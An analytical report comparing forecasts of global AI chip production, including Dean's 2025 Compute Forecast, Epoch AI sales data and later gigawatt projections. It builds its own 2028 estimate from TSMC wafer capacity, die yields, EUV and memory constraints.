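Forecasters of total AI compute have to combine separate limits on wafers, memory, packaging and machines into one growth rate. Many publish only a total in gigawatts, without their assumptions about process nodes. Dean (2025) explained his assumptions about N5 and N3 wafers in *Compute Forecast* in enough detail for readers to check them. He wrote it in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project.

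### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 10 million H100s in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027. He expected this growth of about 2.25x a year to come from chips each year doing 1.35x as much work per unit of silicon area and the industry producing 1.65x as much AI silicon.

Dean expected packaging and HBM to determine how fast chip production grew. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand for HBM. Dean thought both would grow faster, doubling every year. He then divided that twofold growth by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

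Dean judged wafers "very unlikely" to limit AI chips over the next three years, until spring 2028. By his estimate, accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023, and those lines had sometimes run at as little as 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, without counting new fabs. Four doublings of 3% give 48%, not 40%. With the 15% yearly expansion in capacity that Dean expected, the share falls to 27%, or to only about 13% at his own growth rate of 1.65x a year.

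Dean expected wafer supply to limit growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027. If chips kept improving at 1.35x a year, new compute would grow about 1.7x a year.

### How much compute the industry has shipped

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the best public check on Dean's totals. It defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Dean multiplied speed by the number of bits, but for most chips both methods give the same ratio to an H100.

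| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced in the year, Dean | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Sold in the year, Epoch AI's data | 1.3 | 5.3 | 13–14 | About 33 (extrapolated) |
| Total at year end, Dean | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 |
| Total at year end, Epoch AI's data | 1.6 | 6.9 | 20.2 | About 53 (extrapolated) |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are sums of the quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026. The total for the end of 2025 comes from *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026), also published by Epoch. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that appears to use Epoch's data, implies sales of about 4.5 million in the fourth quarter of 2025. The 2026 figures start from that quarter and assume growth of 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch has measured since 2024.

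Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction for many individual chips. For Nvidia, the largest seller, they are more likely to be too low than too high. Epoch compared its model with Nvidia's figures for GPUs shipped outside China by October 2025. The model estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs and 4.3 million Hoppers, while Nvidia claimed 3 million and 4 million. Using Nvidia's counts instead would add a little under a million H100-equivalents.

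The growth rate matters more for 2026. Epoch AI's January data showed growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, but that period includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Epoch AI later found some signs that growth had slowed below 2.5x a year, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, since Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by July 2026.

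For Dean's forecast of 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to be right, growth would have had to slow to about 1.7x a year, which recent sales make unlikely. The forecast averages 6.3 million a quarter across all designers. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October. If 18% of that came from networking, as it did a year earlier, and the rest came from B300s at Epoch's price of $43,000, Nvidia sold about 5 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's TPU shipments added 2 million in the third quarter.

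His total of 100 million for the end of 2027 also looks likely to be reached. From 53 million at the end of 2026, the world would need to buy another 47 million in 2027, only 1.4x what it probably bought in 2026.

### A wrong assumption about wafers and a total that was too low

Dean's forecast was about right on chip efficiency but too low on chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the industry added 2.7x as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. The four largest designers used 2.1x as many logic wafers, so compute per wafer rose about 1.3x. That is close to the 1.35x Dean forecast, while production grew much faster than his forecast of 1.65x. The match on efficiency is rough because the wafer count includes chips that designers had made but not yet sold.

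He was also right that packaging and HBM would be the first bottlenecks, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026 show, but suppliers expanded both faster than he expected. His assumption about wafers failed in less than a year, because by March 2026 SemiAnalysis considered wafers the main limit.

Dean's 40% ceiling may turn out to be nearly correct. Under the assumptions of the section on analysts' models, AI will use about 2 million N3 wafers in 2027, roughly three quarters of them for accelerators. If N5 output stays at 2.5 million wafers and AI uses 300,000 of them, accelerators will take about 38% of combined N3 and N5 output. Counting CPUs and networking chips for AI would bring the share to 48%.

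Dean's forecast mistakenly treated N5 and N3 as one pool of capacity. AI could need 86% of N3 capacity in 2027, while N5 lines still serve many other customers. Dean expected Rubin to use N3 and enter mass production in late 2026, so he could have checked N3 separately.

Dean's forecast was too low, even though missing a shortage would normally make it too high, because the shortage began at a much larger volume than he had planned for. Packaging and memory suppliers expanded past the level where he expected them to limit production, and designers then ran into the next limit. Wafer supply also grew faster than the 15% a year he assumed. Shipments of 3 and 5 nm wafers rose by about half in 2025, partly because TSMC filled idle lines.

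It is too early to test the slowdown to 1.25x, but the capacity estimates are consistent with it. Based on press figures, TSMC's combined N3 and N2 capacity will grow 1.15x to 1.17x during 2027. If N2 capacity grows 70%, combined capacity would grow 1.33x to 1.36x. AI production could grow faster than capacity for a while, because AI designers have only begun to use N2.

If production growth slows to 1.25x in 2028 and efficiency still improves 1.35x, Dean's numbers give about 100 million new H100-equivalents that year and a total of about 200 million. *Weekly*, from the newsletter chipbriefing, quotes a New York Times article, based partly on Epoch's estimates, that puts the world on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. The article's starting figure of 20 million matches Epoch's count of H100-equivalents, so its chips are probably H100-equivalents too.

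### Later forecasts in gigawatts

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on the AI Futures Project's work. It projects growth in world AI compute slowing from 3.4x a year historically to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. The total would rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031.

Europe 2031's 1.25x applies to all the compute in existence, while Dean's rate applies to the chips produced each year. A total that grows from 300 to 373 GW has grown about 1.25x, whether or not chip production rose that year.

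Dean's 2025 starting point was less accurate for power than for compute. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW that year, half the figure in Europe 2031, although his compute total was only about 10% too low. He assumed 750 watts of data centre power per H100-equivalent. A B300 is rated at 1,400 watts and equals about 2.5 H100s, so the chip alone draws about 550 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the true figure for new systems was nearer 1,100 watts.

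Europe 2031 names EUV lithography as the main constraint on growth, but it reached its total by extending another forecast, not by counting EUV machines. According to an earlier draft, the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, meant for a forthcoming *AI 2030* scenario, was 300 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 extended this by a year with a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

Europe 2031 checks the result against the supply of EUV machines. Using Dylan Patel's estimate of machines per gigawatt, it calculates that the machines could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if AI got half of their time. Going from 30 to 373 GW would take about 40% to 44% of all EUV capacity. ASML has since raised its production plans, so the share needed would now be slightly lower.

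Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project lowered its long-range forecast for 2030 from 435 GW in the 2025 version to 300 GW in the newer one. The older figure also fits poorly with Dean's text. If yearly additions grew only 1.25x a year after 2027, his 62 GW at the end of that year would become about 220 GW by the end of 2030. Reaching 435 GW would require yearly additions to grow about 1.8x a year. Reaching 300 GW would also require them to grow faster than 1.25x from Dean's 2027 level, though less growth is needed from the higher level that the world has actually reached.

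EnergyNow (2026) reports a much lower forecast from the energy analytics company Enverus. In its base case, AI chip production grows from about 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. In Epoch's data, the chips sold in 2023 had a total rated power of 1.1 GW, so the two sources probably measure the same thing. By that measure, designers sold about 8 GW of chips in 2025.

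If compute sales grew 2.5x in 2026 while chips became 1.35x more efficient, the figure for 2026 is about 15 GW. Growth of only 1.3x a year after that would bring it to 25 GW in 2028, two years before Enverus expects, so the Enverus base case is very probably too low.

| Forecast | What it measures | End point | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | H100-equivalents in existence | 100 million at end of 2027 | Packaging and HBM, then wafers |
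| AI Futures Project, 2026, reported by Europe 2031 | Gigawatts in existence | 300 GW by 2030 | Supply chain |
| Europe 2031 | Gigawatts in existence | About 370 GW in 2031 | EUV machines |
| Enverus, reported by EnergyNow | Gigawatts of chips produced in a year | 25 GW in 2030 | Packaging in the near term |

The International AI Safety Report 2026 made the weaker claim that chip production was unlikely to stop growing before 2030. All of these forecasts are consistent with that, but they differ on how fast production will grow.

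### The argument that money will slow growth after 2028

Another argument for a slowdown is based on what buyers can afford. The compute they add each year equals their spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Epoch AI's Somala calculated in August 2026 that performance per dollar had improved 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If sales of compute grow 2.5x a year, spending must grow about 1.7x a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled in roughly the three years after GPT-4's release, or about 1.6x a year.

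Spending can't keep growing 1.7x a year for long. Dean expected $1 trillion of AI data centre spending in 2027, which would become $2.9 trillion in 2029 at that rate, and only a handful of companies pay for most of it. If AI revenue didn't grow fast enough to support such budgets, spending would level off and new compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5x a year.

One objection is that chip prices include large profits, which could shrink if buyers stopped raising their budgets. Epoch estimates prices by assuming that Nvidia keeps about 75% of a GPU's price as gross margin. If that fell to 50%, the price would halve and the same budget would buy twice as much compute. But this would be a one-time gain, smaller than two years of ordinary improvement. On the other hand, performance per dollar might improve more slowly once sales stopped growing, because chip designers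 and foundries fund research from their sales.

The money argument and Dean's wafer argument lead to similar growth rates, 1.5x and 1.7x a year, but they imply opposite conditions at the foundries. If money runs short, TSMC will have idle lines and phone makers will easily get wafers, whereas a wafer shortage would leave AI companies with budgets they can't spend.

Evidence from 2026 points to scarce wafers. A funding shortage could still reduce supply in 2028 if it came before about January 2028, when customers finish paying for that year's wafers.

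### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement is about how many wafers AI companies can still take from other buyers. Between 2025 and 2026 the four largest designers' share of 3 and 5 nm wafers probably rose from 10% to about 26%, which let AI production grow far faster than the foundries did. The share can at most double or a little more from its 2027 level of 38% or 48%, and some customers will keep their wafers whatever AI companies offer.

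Enverus expects AI's share of EUV work to rise only from 20–25% in 2025 to about 30% in 2030, with growth coming mainly from added machines. The N3 estimates for 2026 and 2027 already contradict this. Europe 2031's assumption that AI could get half of all EUV time is more plausible.

Forecasters also differ on how fast foundries can respond to a shortage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that compute scaling will slow as it comes to depend on projects that take longer. In the past an AI developer could rent the chips it needed, but further growth requires new data centres and fabs. The wafer data support this, though the effect is delayed. TSMC could raise output quickly in 2025 because it already had the buildings, but most of the fabs it ordered in response to the 2026 shortage open in 2028 or later.

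Growth could therefore be slowest around 2028 and pick up afterwards, which a constant 1.25x does not capture. The International Energy Agency describes a similar pattern for electricity use in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It says bottlenecks make aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term, while investment in chip manufacturing raises the possible upside after 2030.

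Forecasts in gigawatts mostly leave out the gain from new nodes, because power draw tracks silicon area more closely than computing performance. In Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because its chips are less efficient. Moving from N3 to N2 would raise the compute in each new gigawatt without changing a forecast like Europe 2031's.

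Dean counted node gains, but his 1.35x a year will be hard to sustain. It compounds to 2.5x over three years, roughly the time between TSMC's full generations. Dean attributed 1.7x of Rubin's improvement over Blackwell to the move from N4 to N3. TSMC's claims for N2 over N3 imply only 1.27x to 1.32x, so designers would have to find another 1.9x elsewhere, for example in better circuits or simpler arithmetic.

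Nvidia made Blackwell on the same N5 family as the H100, but design changes gave it about 1.26x as much compute per die. That took two years, so the gain was about 1.12x a year. N2's gain, spread over three years, adds about 1.09x a year. Together they give 1.2x a year instead of 1.35x, and with chip production growing 1.25x a year, new compute would grow about 1.5x a year.

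## A worked estimate of the compute that 2028 wafers could yield

Most published forecasts extend a growth rate. This estimate starts instead from how many wafers TSMC will process in 2028, how many of those will go to AI, and how much compute each will yield. The low, middle and high cases below are this report's own calculations from figures in earlier sections, and several inputs are guesses.

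### From wafers to gigawatts

Suppose TSMC averages 200,000 N3 wafers a month in 2028 and 86% of them go to AI, the share that SemiAnalysis models for 2027. By Patel's count, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin servers needs 55,000 N3 wafers. The wafers would then supply:

200,000 × 12 × 0.86 ÷ 55,000 = 37.5 gigawatts

The wafer figure is an average over the year. If N2 capacity rose steadily from 155,000 to 245,000 wafers a month during 2028, using the December level would overstate the year's output by more than a fifth.

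The middle case uses N3 capacity of 200,000 wafers a month, since the press expects 200,000 to 210,000 in 2027. The low case keeps capacity at the 180,000 reported for the end of 2026. The high case uses 250,000, because Global Semi Research expects TSMC to add 50,000 in 2027 to a base of 200,000. Half of the added capacity would come from a new phase of Fab 18 and half from converting Fab 15. The new phase would start mass production in late spring 2027 at the earliest and take a year to reach full output, so 250,000 is generous for early 2028.

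For the N2 family, the middle case uses the press figure of 200,000 wafers a month, and the low and high cases use 150,000 and 250,000. Wccftech's *TSMC's 2nm Process Expected to Be the Next "Revenue Driver"* (2025) relayed the 200,000 figure from DIGITIMES in July 2025, before TSMC announced its target of 70% annual growth, so later articles that repeat it may contain no new information. N2 has much further to grow than N3, since onvista put N2 output at only about 20,000 wafers a month in late September 2026.

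AI's share of the N2 family is less certain than its share of N3. The cases use 30%, 40% and 50% for N2, close to the range estimated earlier from Apple's likely purchases, and 75%, 86% and 90% for N3.

The number of wafers per gigawatt also rises or falls at N2, depending on how designers use the new transistors. If they take the full gain in speed, each wafer draws about 15% more power than on N3, and a gigawatt needs about 48,000 wafers. If they take the full power saving, each wafer draws 14% to 20% less power than on N3, even with its extra transistors. A gigawatt then needs 64,000 to 68,000 wafers, but it does 33% to 43% more work than a gigawatt of N3 chips. The cases use 55,000 for both families, which lies between the two results.

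| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers a month, 2028 average | 180,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| AI's share of N3 | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| N2-family wafers a month, 2028 average | 150,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| AI's share of the N2 family | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| AI wafers in the year | 2.2 million | 3.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Gigawatts from N3 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 49.1 |
| Gigawatts from the N2 family | 9.8 | 17.5 | 27.3 |
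| Total gigawatts | 39 | 55 | 76 |

These totals leave out Chinese chips and accelerators made on N5. They are also based on 2028 wafers, while that year's sales depend mostly on wafers started between July 2027 and July 2028. If the N2 family averages 155,000 wafers a month over that earlier period and AI gets 35% of them, the middle case falls from 55 to about 49 gigawatts.

The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt comes from one analyst firm. TSMC could confirm or correct it, but was not ready to give its wafer content per gigawatt on its October 2025 investor call, according to VectorShift's summary.

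### How many Rubins and TPUs one wafer gives

An estimate of chips per wafer offers a partial check. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 109,000 N3 wafers would yield 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. The same wafers could instead make 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs (TPU v7), or about 14 per wafer.

The die count in the first section gave about 17 two-die accelerators per wafer, 2.7 times as many. That count also applies to Rubin, since HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of Rubin's two compute dies at around 800 mm².

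Much of the gap comes from the other N3 chips that Nvidia sells with each GPU. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switch chips. Vera's compute die is as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If the switch die is about as large, each GPU needs three full-size N3 dies on average instead of two. Rubin also has separate chiplets for input and output, and its network links use 3 nm signal processors. If these parts add half a die, which is a guess, the total is 3.5 dies per GPU, and a wafer yields about 10 Rubins.

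Low die yields could explain the rest. A wafer would produce 6.4 Rubins, at 3.5 dies each, if only about 39% of its dies worked. That is below Epoch AI's usual range of 50% to 85% for advanced nodes. Such a low yield is possible for a very large die early in production, but the supporting chips may also take more silicon than assumed here.

Timing is a weaker explanation. If Chiam and colleagues counted only GPUs finished during 2026, they would have missed those from wafers started late in the year, and the true number per wafer would be higher. Rubin's power use suggests it isn't. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia offers two default settings, 1,800 watts for efficiency and 2,300 watts for speed. At 10 Rubins per wafer, 55,000 wafers would make 550,000 GPUs, and each gigawatt would supply 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, all of which the GPU alone would use at its lower setting. At 6.4 Rubins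 per wafer, each GPU would have 2.8 kilowatts, which leaves power for the CPUs, switches and memory. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the wafer count, because all these estimates except the die count come from SemiAnalysis.

Timing or low yields would reduce the TPU figure too, so they can't easily explain why a wafer gives about twice as many TPUs as Rubins. A Rubin takes about 2.1 times as much N3 silicon as a TPU v7, partly because TPUs connect directly to each other and don't need a switch chip for every two accelerators. Google has not published the area of the TPU's dies, so the figure of 14 can't be checked with a die count.

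### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Rubin's value in H100-equivalents depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chu and colleagues say that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's GB200 version in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. A GB200 chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a Rubin is equivalent to about 8.75 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, the measure Epoch AI uses, and about 4 in 16-bit.

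Early tests suggest that the 8-bit figure is the better guide for running models. Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, about 1.6 times as much as the highest-power version of Blackwell, so its 16-bit speed per watt has hardly improved. Yet Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, found that Rubin gave about twice the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, the rack built around the B300, at ordinary response speeds, and about four times at around 200 tokens a second per user.

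The cloud company CoreWeave produced the Rubin results by testing a pre-production rack on an older model, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. Some of the gain comes from Rubin's memory, which moves data 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's. The gain would probably be smaller for training that still uses 16-bit numbers.

An N3 wafer used for Rubin gives 56 H100-equivalents (6.4 × 8.75), measured by 8-bit performance. Google rates the TPU v7 at 4.6 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times an H100, so a wafer of TPUs gives about 32. If Nvidia uses 60% of AI wafers and other designers' chips perform like the TPU v7, the average is 46. The assumption about other designers' chips is cautious, because they will be selling newer ones in 2028. Based on TSMC's claims for speed and density, an N2 wafer would give about 1.3 times as much compute, or 60 H100-equivalents.

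The middle case then gives 95 million H100-equivalents from N3 and 58 million from the N2 family, a total of 153 million. The low case gives 107 million and the high case 214 million. Counting only chips sold in 2028 reduces the middle case to about 134 million. That is between the roughly 100 million that Dean's growth rates imply for the year and the 200 million that Epoch's measured growth of 2.5x a year would produce.

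### Wafers, nodes and designs as sources of growth

Growth in compute from 2026 to 2028 comes from more wafers, better nodes and better designs. In the earlier estimates, AI chips use about 1.5 million wafers in 2026, of which 1.1 million are N3 and 0.4 million are N5. The middle case for 2028 is twice that total, about 3 million.

Chu and colleagues' account of Rubin helps separate the other two. Nvidia increased the number of processing blocks from 160 to 224, raised the clock speed by 25%, and doubled the width of the arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Together, these changes give the 3.5x improvement (1.4 × 1.25 × 2). The doubled width is a design choice that doesn't speed up 16-bit arithmetic. N3 accounts for much of the increase in blocks and clock speed, but Nvidia also freed space by moving the input and output circuits off the main dies and let the chip draw more power.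 Treating the whole 1.6x gain in 16-bit speed as the gain from N3 therefore overstates the node's contribution.

| Source of growth, 2026 to 2028 | Factor | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More AI wafers | 2.0x | 50% |
| Moving from N5 to N3 and from N3 to N2 | 1.2x | 14% |
| Design changes and lower-precision arithmetic | 1.65x | 36% |
| All three | 4.0x | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale so that factors that multiply together can add up to 100%. The design factor is 1.65x because the calculation applies Nvidia's wider arithmetic units only to the 60% of wafers that are Nvidia's. Dividing the 2028 total by 4.0 gives about 38 million H100-equivalents for 2026, reasonably close to the 33 million estimated from Epoch's sales data. The comparison is loose because chips from some 2026 wafers are sold in 2027, and some 2026 wafers already use the Rubin design.

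The middle case supports the view that the 2 nm class matters more as extra capacity than as faster silicon. The 960,000 N2-family wafers used for AI provide 58 million H100-equivalents. The same number of N3 wafers would provide 44 million, so the better transistors add only about 13 million. Phone makers also free up N3 wafers by moving to N2. If all 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 went to AI instead, they would provide another 20 million.

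TSMC could have built more N3 lines instead of N2 lines. N2 capacity costs substantially more to build, and if it costs 1.3 times as much per wafer, the same money spent on N3 would provide as much AI compute. In that case, the benefit comes from having more fabs, not from using N2. This matters little for 2028, since TSMC has already committed to the buildings and phone makers want N2 anyway.

A shortage of electricity would reverse the conclusion. A data centre with a fixed power supply gains nothing from extra wafers that it can't power, but it could get 33% to 43% more compute from N2 chips that take the full power saving. If wafers remain scarcer than power through 2028, as seems likely, foundry capacity matters more.

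Feynman arrives too late in 2028 to change this balance, and Ibarra and colleagues expect a harder software transition than Rubin's. Rubin can run the low-level routines written for Blackwell, but engineers will need to rewrite many of them for Feynman, so its first users may get less than its peak speed.

### Which input changes the result most

The table changes one input of the middle case at a time. The starting point is 55 gigawatts and 153 million H100-equivalents.

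| Input | Change | Gigawatts | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers a month | 180,000 to 250,000 | 51–64 | 143–176 |
| AI's share of N3 | 75% to 90% | 50–57 | 140–157 |
| N2-family wafers a month | 150,000 to 250,000 | 51–59 | 138–167 |
| AI's share of the N2 family | 30% to 50% | 51–59 | 138–167 |
| Rubins per wafer | From 6.4 to 10 | 74 | 215 |
| Power setting of Nvidia's GPUs | 40% more GPUs per gigawatt | 46 | 153 |
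| Arithmetic used to rate Rubin | 16-bit instead of 8-bit | 55 | 93 |

Using a different estimate of capacity or of AI's share changes the compute total by at most about 16%. Changing either the number of working Rubins per wafer or the choice of arithmetic changes it by about 40%. The total therefore depends more on die yield and chip design than on whether N2 capacity will be 150,000 or 250,000 wafers a month.

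The number of Rubins per wafer could well rise by 2028, because yields usually improve as a product matures. At a 60% die yield, the earlier calculation gives 10 per wafer. The choice of arithmetic changes the compute count, not the number of chips. If designers and customers move more of their work to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, the higher count will be more useful.

The power row uses Nvidia's claim that its power management software lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget, with little effect on performance. Applying this to Nvidia's share of the middle case reduces the total from 55 to 46 gigawatts and leaves the compute almost unchanged.

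### Limits from EUV machines and memory

The three cases count only logic wafers, but by Patel's figures each gigawatt also needs about 2 million EUV lithography exposures and 170,000 memory wafers.

ASML's planned output would bring the number of EUV machines in use to between 400 and 450 by the end of 2027. At the speed Patel assumes, they could make 236 to 266 million exposures a year. The middle case would use 41% to 47% of these exposures and the high case 57% to 65%. If AI can get at most half of the machines' time, the ceiling is 59 to 67 gigawatts. Faster new machines would raise that ceiling somewhat.

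Memory is harder to estimate because no public forecast gives 2028 output in wafers, but two SemiAnalysis estimates give a rough figure for 2026. Chiam and colleagues' numbers imply that customers want about 50 billion gigabytes of DRAM that year, including about 4.4 billion gigabytes of HBM. Patel's 170,000 DRAM wafers supply a gigawatt of Rubin systems, which holds about 100 million gigabytes of HBM and 270 million of ordinary DRAM. Since HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, these figures imply world output of 16 to 17 million DRAM wafers a year.

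Suppose that memory output grows 15% by 2028, to between 18 and 20 million wafers, and that AI can take half. Both the growth rate and AI's share are guesses, but Patel expects few new memory fabs before late 2027 or 2028. Memory would then limit AI compute to 54 to 59 gigawatts, slightly below the limit from EUV.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts before limits | 39 | 55 | 76 |
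| Share of EUV machine time | 30–33% | 41–47% | 57–65% |
| Memory wafers needed | 6.7 million | 9.4 million | 13.0 million |
| Share of 2028 DRAM wafers | 34–37% | 47–51% | 65–71% |
| Gigawatts after limits | 39 | About 55 | 54–59 |
| Millions of H100-equivalents after limits | 107 | About 153 | 151–165 |

The low case fits within both limits, and the middle case only just fits within the memory limit. That limit reduces the high case to about the same level as the middle one, so logic wafers beyond the middle case would be of little use without more memory. It also limits any gain from better yields, because each extra Rubin needs its own HBM.

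Buyers could support more gigawatts with the same memory supply by buying less memory for the CPUs. Chu and colleagues say each Vera CPU can have as little as 1,024 GB instead of the maximum of 1,536 GB. The smaller amount would save 13% to 16% of the memory wafers needed per gigawatt and raise the memory ceiling to between 62 and 69 gigawatts. The EUV limit would then matter about as much as the memory limit, and the high case could reach 60 to 65 gigawatts, or roughly 170 to 180 million H100-equivalents.

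Larger memory stacks would instead lower the ceiling. Rubin Ultra is planned to have about twice as much HBM per GPU die as Rubin. If all of 2028's accelerators carried that much, a gigawatt would need 260,000 to 270,000 memory wafers, and the ceiling would fall to between 34 and 38 gigawatts, below even the low case. Many of the chips sold will have less memory, so the real ceiling should be higher.

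Rubin Ultra's design is uncertain. HWCooling relays unconfirmed reports that Nvidia has cancelled a four-die Rubin package because of technical problems, although Rubin HPC appears to use one. If memory is scarce, Nvidia could also fit less HBM to each GPU than it planned, which would let it sell more GPUs but leave each with less room for large models.
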